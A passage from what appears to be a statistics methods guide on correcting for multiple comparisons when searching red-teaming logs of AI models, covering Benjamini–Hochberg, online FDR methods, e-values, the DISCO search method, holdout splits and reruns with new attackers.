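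### Which questions belong together

A family is the set of tests that an analyst corrects together. Its size usually matters more than the choice of procedure. Suppose the same ten p-values were the smallest from a search of 1,000 questions. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds at 10% would then start at 0.0001 and rise by 0.0001 with each rank. The smallest p-value, 0.0002, is above the first threshold, and the others are far above theirs, so there would be no findings instead of seven.

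If none of the 1,000 patterns were real, chance alone would produce about 43 p-values of 0.043 or lower, so finding seven is no sign of a real pattern.

An analyst who searched 1,000 questions and then tested only the ten most striking still has a family of 1,000. For a related procedure, Wang and Ramdas multiply the target by the fraction of tests that the analyst selected by looking at the data. Selecting ten of 1,000 lowers a 10% target to 0.1%, which gives the same thresholds as correcting for all 1,000. But if the analyst chose the ten questions before looking at the log, because of a theory or an earlier incident, the family is ten.

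Studies often split their tests into smaller families. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares how much human and machine writing varies over time, using 20 features of the text. It applies Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% separately to each set of 20 tests. There is one set for each combination of model and prompt type, plus further sets for two other measures of variation, for a total of 30 families and 600 tests. This split suits a claim about one model under one kind of prompt. But if no differences existed anywhere and the families were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 79%. A reader who picks the most striking result from all 30 families needs a correction for all 600 tests.

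Adding questions can also make a correction too lenient. Suppose one of ten p-values is 0.04 and the other nine are high. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% gives no findings, because the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.01. The analyst then adds ten patterns already known to be real, such as "longer conversations contain more tool calls", each with a p-value near zero. The 0.04 is now the eleventh smallest of 20, its threshold is 0.055, and it passes. The FDR guarantee applies to the list of 11 findings as a whole and not to the one new claim on it, so known patterns should be left out of the family of tests.

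A workable rule is that the family of tests to correct for should include every test whose result could have led to the same claim. If the claim is "we found a weakness in model A", the family is every feature the analyst checked for model A, and if the claim is "we found a weakness", it is every feature checked for all four models. The analyst should write down the family and the target error rate before calculating any p-values, because it is easy to justify a favourable choice after seeing the results.

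The Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0008 would be too strict for the 60 versions of the deadline analysis because they overlap. The analyst can instead shuffle the deadline labels among each attacker's own transcripts, keeping each transcript's labels under the three definitions of a deadline together, then rerun all 60 versions and record the smallest p-value. The analyst repeats this a few thousand times. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the one from the real data.

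Sometimes nobody can count how many patterns were tested. A language model that reads a sample of transcripts and proposes ten patterns has in effect tested many more than ten, so no correction on the same transcripts is defensible. The analyst can instead test the ten patterns on transcripts that the model did not read, and correct for ten tests.

### Searches that keep growing

The procedures described so far need all the p-values at once. A team that adds questions every week would have to redo the correction for the whole list each time, and might have to withdraw findings it had already announced. Online procedures avoid this by deciding on each question as it arrives.

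Alpha-investing, an early method of this kind, treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and each finding adds some back (*Online error control for platform trials*, 2022). In its original form, the method limits only a modified FDR, the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings, which can differ greatly from the ordinary FDR. If nine searches in ten report a single false finding and the tenth reports 91 true ones, the modified rate is 9% but the ordinary FDR is 90%. *SAFFRON* (2018) attributes this weakness to the rule of using a fixed fraction of the remaining budget, and describes a corrected version that limits the ordinary FDR when the tests are independent.

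LORD, a later method, keeps a running estimate of the false discovery proportion below the target. The thresholds used so far must add up to no more than the target multiplied by the number of findings, or by one if there are none. With a 10% target, an analyst who tests every question at a threshold of 0.01 reaches the limit of 0.10 after ten questions if there is at most one finding. A second finding raises the limit to 0.20, and a third to 0.30. The survey *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) describes an improved version, LORD++, as the online counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg.

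With SAFFRON, the amount of error budget a test uses depends on its p-value. If the cut-off is 0.5, for example, a test with a p-value below it uses none of the budget, and a test with one above it uses twice the usual amount. When a pattern is absent, the p-value falls on each side about half the time, so the test uses the usual amount on average. Tests of real patterns use almost none, because their p-values are usually low. SAFFRON therefore tends to find more than LORD when many of the patterns are real. With any of these methods, a long run of poor questions leaves little budget for a good one, so the team should ask its most plausible questions first.

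LORD and SAFFRON limit the ordinary FDR if the p-values are independent. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends this to tests that are positively related to nearby tests in the sequence. Repeated questions about one stored log fit neither case, because every test uses the same 20,000 transcripts and the analyst thinks of the fiftieth question after seeing 49 answers drawn from them. The methods suit a growing log if each week's questions concern only that week's new transcripts and the same few attackers do not dominate every week.

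Software can violate the assumptions behind these corrections without anyone noticing. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) considers an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that an online procedure controls the FDR. It also warns that code written by a language model might accidentally train a model on the validation data. The p-values would then be too low, and no correction could repair them.

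### E-values

An e-value is an alternative to a p-value that makes it easier to combine evidence over time. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the pattern is absent. An analyst can think of it as the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis, on terms that are fair or worse for the analyst if that hypothesis is true. An e-value of 20 means the bet turned $1 into $20. If the pattern is absent, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20.

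If each month's new transcripts give a separate e-value, the analyst can multiply these values together. Values of 3, 4 and 2 over three months give 24. If the pattern is absent, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the analyst may check it every month and stop at any time. A p-value that a dashboard recalculates daily does not limit the chance of a false positive in this way.

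The e-BH procedure of Wang and Ramdas applies the Benjamini–Hochberg idea to e-values. The analyst sorts them from largest to smallest, looks for the largest *k* at which

*k* × (*k*-th largest e-value) / *K* ≥ 1/*α*

and declares those *k* patterns to be findings. With ten patterns and a 10% target, a single finding needs an e-value of 100, two need at least 50 each, and five need at least 20 each.

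This controls the FDR however the e-values are related. If there are *R* findings, each has an e-value of at least *K*/(*αR*), so 1/*R* is at most *α*/*K* times its e-value. The false discovery proportion is the sum of 1/*R* over the false findings, so it is at most *α*/*K* times the sum of the e-values of all the absent patterns. Each of these e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most *K* of them, so the average proportion, which is the FDR, is at most *α*.

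The disadvantage of e-BH is lower power. An analyst can convert a p-value to an e-value with the formula *κp*<sup>*κ*−1</sup>, where *κ* is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With *κ* = 0.5, the smallest p-value on the list of ten, 0.0002, becomes an e-value of about 35, and basic e-BH at 10% gives no findings. With *κ* = 0.2, it becomes about 182, and there is one finding, compared with seven from Benjamini–Hochberg. Extra information about the e-values' distribution can recover some of the lost power, but *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often has an FDR far below its target, so it misses patterns it could have reported without exceeding that target.

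E-BH works however the tested patterns are related, but each e-value must still be valid by itself. For example, if one skilled attacker creates a false pattern in January and returns in February and March, multiplying the three monthly e-values strengthens the false evidence.

### How DISCO works

Madras and colleagues lost an average of 36% of their true discoveries when they corrected with e-BH, partly because e-BH requires the number of patterns, *K*, in advance. If a search allows for 30 patterns but tests only 12, every e-value must be 2.5 times as large as it would need to be with *K* set to 12. Their own method, DISCO, uses the number of patterns the search actually tested.

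1. **Propose.** A language model either returns to a pattern it has already tested or writes a new one. It fixes the statistical test for each new pattern before any prompts exist.
2. **Gather evidence.** A separate call to a language model writes 20 to 50 new prompts, the target model responds, and the test gives a p-value.
3. **Accumulate.** The software converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into a running total for that pattern, which starts at 1.
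4. **Coarsen.** The searching model learns only which broad range the total is in, such as below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, or 50 and above. It never sees the target's responses.
5. **Freeze.** Testing of a pattern ends when its total reaches 50 or after three rounds. In the experiments, the search also abandoned any pattern whose total fell below 0.99.
6. **Select.** When the prompts run out, the software applies e-BH to every pattern tested, including the abandoned ones, with a slightly adjusted target.

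Coarsening the totals makes it safe to count the patterns afterwards. The proof for e-BH treats the number of patterns, *K*, as fixed. A searcher who could see the exact totals might stop proposing patterns whenever one that wasn't really there happened to look strong, which would make *K* smallest when the false evidence was largest. If the searcher knows only the range, *K* can depend on the range but not on the exact total within it.

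The resulting guarantee has two parts:

FDR ≤ *α* × *E* + (maximum number of patterns) × *P*

Here *P* is the probability that an absent pattern reaches the freezing point, and *E* is the average final total of an absent pattern that does not. For a nominal target of 5% and at most 30 patterns, the limit is 5.2% with a freezing point of 200 and *κ* = 0.5, but 12% with a freezing point of 50 and *κ* = 0.2. The adjusted target in the last step compensates for this.

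The table shows how many discoveries per search also passed the retest, on average, and the estimated share of findings that were false. The target false discovery rate (FDR) was 10%.

| Method | True discoveries, text tasks | True discoveries, image tasks | False share, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no correction | 4.01 | 3.53 | 27%, 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.03 | 2.38 | 2%, 10% |
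| Round-by-round search with e-BH and *K* fixed in advance | 4.39 | 4.11 | 1%, 0% |
| DISCO | 7.11 | 6.92 | 0%, 1% |
| Round-by-round search, each pattern declared at an e-value of 10 | 7.86 | 5.92 | 1%, 1% |

DISCO more than made up for the loss, making over 60% more true discoveries than the closest method with the same guarantee. It also made more than the uncorrected investigator agent did with the same number of prompts. Part of the gain comes from directing prompts to promising patterns round by round, since the version with a fixed *K* also did better than the uncorrected agent. Hiding the responses from the searching model did not reduce the number of true discoveries. On the text tasks, the version that saw only broad ranges made 8.94, compared with 5.28 for a version that saw the exact totals. DISCO did badly on the symmetry task, with about one true discovery per search, compared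 with 2.25 for the uncorrected agent.

The last row shows a simpler method that does not control the FDR but did about as well. However, its FDR exceeded the target in a simulated search where real patterns were rare, which is the more likely situation in a safety log.

DISCO was designed for a model that can answer new prompts, and most of its assumptions fail on a stored log. It assumes that each response depends only on its prompt, not on anything that came before. A log's responses are fixed, so testing the same transcripts again adds no evidence, and multiplying the two e-values counts the same evidence twice. DISCO also assumes that the searcher has not seen the responses, but an analyst usually gets ideas by reading them. Finally, it assumes that the p-values of absent patterns have a known distribution, which is hard to guarantee when the same attackers appear repeatedly. Madras and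 colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for p-values that are valid but have an unknown distribution. With 30 patterns and a freezing point of 50, this guarantee is useless because it adds 60 percentage points to the FDR limit.

The freezing rule is the only assumption an analyst can always meet. Madras and colleagues leave data reuse as an open problem. An analyst could randomly divide the 200 attackers in the example database into 20 groups of ten and use each group's transcripts in only one round. Each round would then have close to fresh data, but the analyst could run only 20 rounds.

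### The case against correcting

Some researchers think analysts should not correct for multiple questions at all. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) credits the clearest objection to Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Rothman argued that a correction reduces false findings only by missing more real ones. He said routine correction treats chance as the first explanation for everything, whereas science assumes nature follows regular laws. In his view, scientists make fewer errors without corrections when the data are real observations rather than random numbers, and they should not be afraid to explore leads that may prove wrong.

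We can check the claim about fewer errors for a log search. The table shows the total number of false findings and missed patterns in a search of 1,000 questions, assuming that all the real patterns are equally strong and that the tests have 60% power at the 0.05 threshold.

| Method | Errors if 50 patterns are real | Errors if 500 patterns are real |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, threshold 0.05 | 67.5 (47.5 false, 20 missed) | 225 (25 false, 200 missed) |
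| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 45 (0.6 false, 44 missed) | 266 (13 false, 253 missed) |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 48 (almost all missed) | 484 (almost all missed) |

Rothman is right if half of the questions concern real patterns, as may be true of a short list of well-founded hypotheses, but wrong if only one in 20 does. The Ontario search for links between star signs and illness also used real observations, yet 22 of the 24 associations that the researchers retested did not replicate. In the table, a missed pattern and a false one count as equally bad, so a team for which one is much worse could reach a different conclusion.

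*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, an article in the *British Medical Journal*, objects that a correction makes the meaning of one finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. This does seem odd, since the transcripts about deadlines are the same whatever else the analyst looked at. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) similarly calls it a fallacy to use the error rate for a whole family of tests to draw conclusions about individual hypotheses. This argument holds for a claim that the analyst would have reported whatever the result, but not for one reported because its p-value was among the lowest of 1,000, since the analyst then chose it by comparing it with the other 999.

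The *British Medical Journal* article also says that the Bonferroni method concerns only the hypothesis that every pattern is absent, and that this hypothesis is rarely of interest. Andrew Frane replies in the *Journal of Modern Applied Statistical Methods* that the correction limits false findings even when some of the patterns are real, and that it allows a separate conclusion about each one. Frane is correct, because the argument about adding up ten chances of 0.5% works for any number of absent patterns.

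The article's advice to describe which tests were done and why is good practice, but a reader who receives 1,000 uncorrected p-values still has to work out how many to believe. Rothman's strongest point is the warning against discarding leads. An analyst can follow this warning by using a lenient FDR target for exploration and keeping the full ranked list, so that a pattern that narrowly misses the target can be tested later.

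### Shrinking estimates instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, agree that standard corrections are a poor solution, but for a different reason. They doubt that any difference is exactly zero, and worry more about getting the direction or size of a difference wrong. They recommend a hierarchical model, which shrinks the estimates towards their average. A standard correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens the uncertainty around them.

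They tested this by simulating the effects of exam coaching in eight schools, which gives 28 pairs to compare. The standard errors of the estimated effects in individual schools were 9 to 18 points.

| True spread between schools (standard deviation) | Method | Significant comparisons | Correct direction, among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Ordinary, uncorrected | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Hierarchical model | 0.5% | 89% |
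| 10 points | Ordinary, uncorrected | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Hierarchical model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, 47% of the ordinary analyses produced at least one significant comparison, compared with 5% of the hierarchical ones. The hierarchical model therefore acted much like a correction, without anyone specifying how many comparisons to allow for.

The amount of shrinkage depends on how much the groups really differ. If each group's estimate has a standard error *s* and the true values have a standard deviation *t*, the z-score for a difference between two groups becomes

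shrunken z-score = ordinary z-score / √(1 + *s*²/*t*²)

Suppose the example database contains 12 types of attack, and each type's success rate has a standard error of 1 percentage point after allowing for repeated attackers. Two types differ by 4.2 points, which gives an ordinary z-score of 3. If the true rates of the 12 types have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the estimated difference shrinks to about 0.85 points and the z-score to 1.3. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference shrinks only to about 3.8 points and the z-score to 2.8. The analyst estimates this standard deviation from the 12 observed rates.

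Shrinkage is better than correction for this kind of question because it gives a usable estimate for every type of attack and reduces the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest difference. But it requires groups that the analyst has no prior reason to rank, and enough of them to estimate the spread. Twelve types of attack or 44 scenarios may qualify, but four models are too few. A thousand unrelated features proposed by a language model have no meaningful common average to shrink their estimates toward. Shrinkage also cannot account for a grouping that the analyst tried and dropped.

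Gelman and colleagues accept much of this. They say FDR methods may make particular sense in genetics, where a few effects are real and a vast number are zero. A broad search of a safety log is closer to that case than to the eight schools example. Gelman and colleagues also concede that a standard correction would have helped in the study of attractive parents and daughters. They count 20 comparisons that the researcher could reasonably have made, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0025. The reported p-value was 0.015, so the result would not have been significant after correction.

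### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the analyst will do with the findings and on whether new data are available.

| Situation | Method | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One claim, stated before anyone saw the data | No correction | That only one analysis could have supported the claim |
| A few claims, any of which could hold back a release | Holm at 5% | That the family includes every claim considered |
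| A finished search that produces leads to follow up | Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, or its closed version | That known patterns are not in the family |
| The same search, with tests related in unknown ways and costly false leads | Closed Benjamini–Yekutieli at 10% | That the loss of power is acceptable |
| Many versions of one question | Shuffling, with the smallest p-value from each shuffle | That the shuffles keep the structure of the data |
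| New questions every week, with new transcripts for each | LORD or SAFFRON | That no question uses transcripts that suggested it |
| The same patterns, retested as transcripts arrive | E-values and e-BH | That each batch is new evidence |
| A model that can still answer new prompts | DISCO | That the searching model sees only the broad ranges |
| Rates for a dozen or more similar groups | A hierarchical model | That there is no prior reason to rank the groups |

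If two rows apply, the analyst can combine their methods, for example by shrinking the rates for attack types and using Benjamini–Hochberg for a separate search of message features. If nobody knows how many patterns the searcher considered, none of these methods applies, and the analyst needs to test the patterns on unseen transcripts.

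## Holding back part of the log for testing

Before searching the log, an analyst can set part of it aside as a holdout, which provides unseen transcripts without new attacks. Because the holdout plays no role in suggesting a pattern, it gives a fair test of whether the pattern is a chance finding, even if nobody knows how many patterns were considered in the search.

### The procedure

1. **Split.** Before anyone reads the transcripts, a program randomly assigns them to a search half and a held-back half. It stores the held-back half where neither the analyst nor any AI agent doing the search can open it.
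2. **Search.** The analyst explores the search half freely with charts, scanners and language models.
3. **Write down the surviving claims.** Each entry states the direction of the difference, the transcripts it covers, the exact version of the scanner and the statistical test.
4. **Test.** The analyst runs each test once on the held-back half and corrects for the number of claims on the list.

The split belongs between preparing the database and exploring the logs in the seven-step procedure of Dubois and colleagues. The held-back half also gives a better estimate of a pattern's size, because the search exaggerates the difference in the other half.

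### Choosing what to split by

The program can split the log by assigning each transcript at random, or it can keep all the transcripts from one attacker, task, period or model in the same part. This choice determines which spurious patterns the test can expose.

| Split by | Spurious patterns it can expose | Spurious patterns it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Chance differences between single transcripts | Anything that transcripts in both halves share |
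| Attacker | One person's skill or habits | Faulty tasks |
| Task | A faulty task or an unusual scenario | Skilled attackers who worked on many tasks |
| Date | Temporary conditions, such as a prize rule | Attackers and tasks present throughout |
| Model | A quirk of one model | Attackers and tasks common to all the models |

None of these splits exposes a scanner's consistent mistakes.

Splitting by attacker is the best default for a claim about attackers' messages. A claim about new kinds of task needs a split by task. *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) similarly recommends that the final ranking use some scenarios that competitors could not tune their methods to. The analyst should hold back the latest transcripts for a claim about the future. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reports that successful entrants in six contests held back a period as long as the one they had to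 forecast. Splitting by model is the weakest option in the example database because each half would contain only two models, which is too few to support a claim about models in general.

An analyst worried about both attackers and tasks can search the transcripts from half of the attackers on half of the tasks, then test on those from the other attackers on the other tasks. In the example database, this would leave about 5,000 transcripts for each stage and 10,000 in neither.

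In real competitions, a few people write most of the messages, so a random split by attacker could put most of the data in one half. The program can prevent this by pairing attackers who made similar numbers of attempts and randomly assigning one member of each pair to each half.

### Why splitting by transcript leaks

The skilled attacker in the example database mentions a deadline in all 100 attempts and succeeds in 25. If the program splits the log by transcript, about 50 of those attempts go into each half. In both halves, attacks that mention a deadline succeed about 6.0% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the rest, so the holdout appears to confirm the false pattern. If the program splits the log by attacker, all 100 attempts go into the same half. Attacks that mention a deadline succeed about 6.9% of the time in that half, but 5.0% in the other.

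The same problem affects weaker differences between many attackers. Suppose the analyst searches 100 traits of attackers, such as whether they write messages with software, and none of the traits makes a difference. Each trait is shared by half of the attackers, and the correlation within attackers is 0.05. A trait survives if its p-value is below 0.05 in both the search half and the held-back half, and the difference has the same direction in both.

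| Split by | Test | False findings in the search half | False findings that survive the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Ordinary | 29 | 16 |
| Transcript | Allows for repeated attackers | 5 | 1.8 |
| Attacker | Ordinary | 42 | 9 |
| Attacker | Allows for repeated attackers | 5 | 0.1 |

Splitting by transcript puts the same 200 attackers in both halves. If the attackers with a certain trait happen to be more skilled, they are more skilled in both halves, so the differences estimated from the two halves have a correlation of about 0.72. Even with a test that allows for repeated attackers, the holdout passes about 35% of the false findings that reach it when the log is split by transcript, compared with 2.5% when it is split by attacker.

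### What the split costs

Halving the data reduces power. If a test of one claim has 80% power on the whole log, it has about 51% on half of it.

In a large search, part of this loss is offset because the held-back half needs a smaller correction for multiple questions. Suppose that half of the transcripts in the example database share a feature that raises the success rate from 4.25% to 5.75%, and that the feature varies at random within each attacker's messages. The analyst asks 1,000 questions, almost all about patterns that don't exist, and retests the ten with the lowest p-values on the held-back half. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00005 for 1,000 tests but 0.005 for ten.

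| Method | Chance of detecting the real pattern |
|---|---|
| Whole log, corrected for 1,000 tests | 79% |
| Held-back half, corrected for 1,000 tests | 27% |
| Held-back half, corrected for ten tests | 74% |
| Reaching the list of ten, then passing the test | 59% |

The last row is the fair one to compare with the first, because the pattern has only an 81% chance of making the list. An analyst who can count all 1,000 questions would therefore do better to use the whole log and correct for all of them. Holding back part of the log is worthwhile when nobody can count the questions.

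A short list also helps when the analyst tests a live model. Madras and colleagues had to divide their test prompts among the proposed patterns, so each pattern typically received only about 25 to 65 prompts. With a stored log, the analyst can test every claim on the whole held-back half, so the only disadvantage of a longer list is that each claim must meet a stricter threshold.

### How a holdout wears out

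Suppose the deadline claim fails on the held-back half, but the output shows a large difference for one of the four models. The analyst returns to the search half, finds some support for a claim about that model, and tests it on the held-back half, even though the idea for the claim came from there.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a test set is no longer a true test set once information from it has reached the person building the model. It recommends keeping several test sets and using each one for development after a round of testing. The analyst of the example database could divide the 100 held-back attackers into four groups of 25 and open one group per round, but each test would then use only a quarter of the held-back data.

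Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how badly reusing a holdout can mislead by simulating an analyst who works with pure noise. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels picked at random with equal probability, and put half of the records in a holdout. Since the attributes are unrelated to the labels, no method can predict the labels with a true accuracy above 50%.

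The simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then combined 500 of these attributes into a simple vote. On the same holdout, the vote appeared to be right more than 63% of the time.

About 500 of the 10,000 attributes would pass this filter by chance. Their correlations with the holdout labels would average only about 0.015, but they add up in the vote. An analyst of a red-teaming database would make the same mistake by keeping every message feature that seemed to help attackers in both halves of the log, combining those features into a risk score, and checking the score on the held-back half.

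### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm for reusing a holdout more safely. The analyst can read all of the search data but can learn about the holdout only by sending queries to the algorithm. Each query is for the average of some score between 0 and 1, such as whether an attack succeeded. Whoever runs the algorithm chooses a tolerance *T*, a noise level *σ* and a budget *B*.

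1. Add random noise to *T* to get a working threshold.
2. For each query, calculate the average in the search data and in the holdout.
3. Compare the gap between the two averages with the working threshold plus fresh noise.
4. If the gap is smaller, return the average from the search data. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average with noise added, subtract one from the budget, and draw new noise for the working threshold.
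6. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak, whose scale is 2*σ* in step 1, 4*σ* in step 3 and *σ* in step 5. This noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that changing any one record in the holdout would barely change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns little about chance patterns in the holdout that they could overfit to.

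In the simulation, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. With a tolerance of 0.04, the accuracy it reported was off by at most about 4 percentage points. In another simulation, where 20 of the attributes had a weak real relationship with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout is much less useful for a typical safety log. In theory, the number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, if few of them reveal overfitting. But for 100 answers, each within 5 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence overall and a budget of ten queries that reveal overfitting, the formula in the proof requires about 55 million independent records. Half of the example database has 10,000 transcripts from 100 attackers. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the values in their proof for direct use, and their simulation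 used a lower tolerance and less noise than the proof requires.

A tolerance of 4 points is also too wide for rare behaviour. If one type of attack succeeded 8% of the time in the search data and 5% in the holdout, Thresholdout would usually return 8%, which the analyst would take as confirmation. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes another approach, using such tools to generate hypotheses and then confirming the hypotheses on separate data before publication.

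### Revealing less about each result

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Entrants therefore cannot learn from small, accidental changes in their scores.

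To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt submitted random predictions and combined the ones that happened to score well. The error produced by this attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions under the usual scoring system, but it stayed within the range expected by chance under the Ladder.

The Ladder would suit a team that keeps improving one predictor of successful attacks, but not a team testing separate patterns that have no common score to beat. It also protects less well when many people share a holdout. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

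Another method from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, is easier to adapt to a list of patterns. It answers each question about the holdout with only yes or no and stops after a set number of yes answers. The analyst's next question can depend on the holdout only through the earlier answers, so the proof corrects for the number of possible sequences of answers.

The same counting argument gives the threshold that keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% when the analyst tests up to ten claims one after another, learns only whether each one passed, and uses those results to choose the next.

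| Rule for stopping | Threshold for each claim |
|---|---|
| Stop at the first pass | 0.005 |
| Stop at the second pass | 0.0009 |
| Test all ten regardless | 0.00005 |

An analyst who stops at the first pass needs no stricter a threshold than one who fixes all ten claims in advance. Every earlier claim must have failed, so the analyst could have followed only one sequence of claims. These thresholds do not apply if the analyst sees p-values, charts or subgroup results, because such output reveals much more than whether a claim passed.

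### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, and this has done less damage than theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning models on the old test sets for almost ten years.

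Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If years of tuning had caused the drop, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

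That study could not fully separate the effect of reuse from the effect of harder images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, published the same year by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, avoided the problem by using data from Kaggle, a competition platform that usually splits each test set at random. Entrants see their scores on one part during the contest, and the other part decides the final ranking. The paper compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting, even in a contest with 35,247 submissions. Among the top entries, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

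Of the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, five had unusually large gaps. Four of these had very little data in at least one part of the test set, including one with about 4,000 examples from only seven people. In the fifth, the split was not properly random.

These results date from 2019, but later work on related questions is broadly consistent with them. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings and found no overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of them. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper about generative AI, cites the 2019 findings as evidence that reusing test data was not the main problem. However, the 2019 studies tested classifiers, and neither examined whether a language model had seen the test questions during training.

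### Whether this applies to patterns in logs

This evidence is only weakly reassuring about patterns found by searching a log. An error of 1 percentage point hardly matters for a classifier that is 80% accurate, but it is almost as large as the deadline difference of 1.1 points.

Competitors and log analysts also use the holdout differently. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse is often harmless in competitions because competitors mainly check whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best, which has much the same effect as the Ladder. An analyst who looks up results for one subgroup after another has no such safeguard. Competitors also have real improvements to find, whereas most of the patterns checked in a broad log search may not exist.

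Safety logs often resemble the outlier Kaggle competitions more than the typical ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. The held-back half of the example database has just that many transcripts, but for a trait that is constant within each attacker, they provide only about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. A team can reasonably reuse such a holdout a few times if it counts every test and reveals only whether each one passed or failed, but not as freely as competitors reuse a leaderboard.

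### What goes wrong in practice

Once a log has been published and widely read, an analyst can no longer hold part of it back for testing. Kirgis and colleagues report that leaderboards such as SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, which rank AI agents on software and command-line tasks, have begun to release their logs. This makes results easier to check, but it also lets earlier findings from the logs shape later hypotheses about them. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes the same effect in machine learning, where newer models inherit some information about the test set from published ones. A publisher could release the transcripts of half the attackers and keep the rest for testing claims that outsiders submit. Kirgis and colleagues propose a related measure, gated access for independent evaluators, to address concerns about contamination and privacy.

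If a language model's training data included a published log or articles about it, the model may propose patterns that it learned from the held-back half. Hiding the files during the search does not solve this problem. The safest holdout is a set of unpublished transcripts from after the model's training cutoff.

Holding back half of the log makes patterns in rare behaviour harder to test. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20 of the 20,000 transcripts. Half of the transcripts have a certain feature, and the behaviour is three times as likely in those as in the rest. A test at the 0.05 threshold has about 62% power with all 20 cases, but only about 24% with ten cases in the held-back half. The analyst can describe the 20 incidents accurately, but testing the pattern will probably require new transcripts.

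If a team refines a scanner's rubric by reading transcripts from both halves of the log, the held-back half is no longer an independent test. The team should develop the scanner on the search half only, freeze its wording and version, and then run it on the held-back half. If the team later uses human labels from the held-back half to write a new rubric, it needs a fresh holdout.

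## Registering a claim and testing it on new transcripts

A holdout can show that a pattern in a log is more than chance, but its transcripts usually come from the same models, settings and scanner as the rest of the log. New transcripts can differ from the log in any way the analyst chooses. The analyst can also test whether deadlines cause attacks to succeed by deciding which messages mention a deadline, instead of depending on the attackers' choices.

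### What each kind of rerun tests

| What changes | What the rerun tests | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's replies | Whether the original replies were a lucky draw | The wording of the prompts and the skill of their writers |
| The wording of the prompts | Whether the pattern depends on particular phrases | Other features of the old messages |
| The attackers | Whether the pattern came from a few people's skill or habits | Faulty tasks and quirks of the model |
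| The model | Whether the pattern extends beyond one model | Faulty tasks |

None of these reruns exposes a scanner's consistent mistakes unless the analyst also changes the scanner or has people label a sample.

Resending old prompts takes the least work. The analyst should draw them at random from the whole log, including the attacks that failed. If every message in the example database had the same 5% chance of success, only about 50 of the 1,000 successful ones would succeed again. An analyst who retested only those 1,000 might wrongly conclude that the developer had fixed the model.

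A long conversation is harder to repeat, because the attacker's later messages respond to the model's earlier replies. If the model answers differently the second time, those later messages may make no sense. The analyst can instead restart the conversation from a chosen point and compare only what follows.

Rewording gives the analyst more control. The analyst can make two versions of each of 1,000 old messages, one with a deadline and one with a neutral sentence of the same length, so that the original writer's skill affects both versions equally. Several wordings of the deadline are better than one, since a single phrase could work for an unrelated reason.

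The strongest test of a claim about people's attacks on one model is to recruit new attackers. The analyst can randomly choose which of each recruit's attempts must mention a deadline, so that skilled people contribute equally to the attempts with and without one. Recruiting is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to try resending the original attacks first, which is cheaper. If a pattern appears again when the original attacks are resent but not with new attackers, it probably came from the original people.

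### How many transcripts a repeat needs

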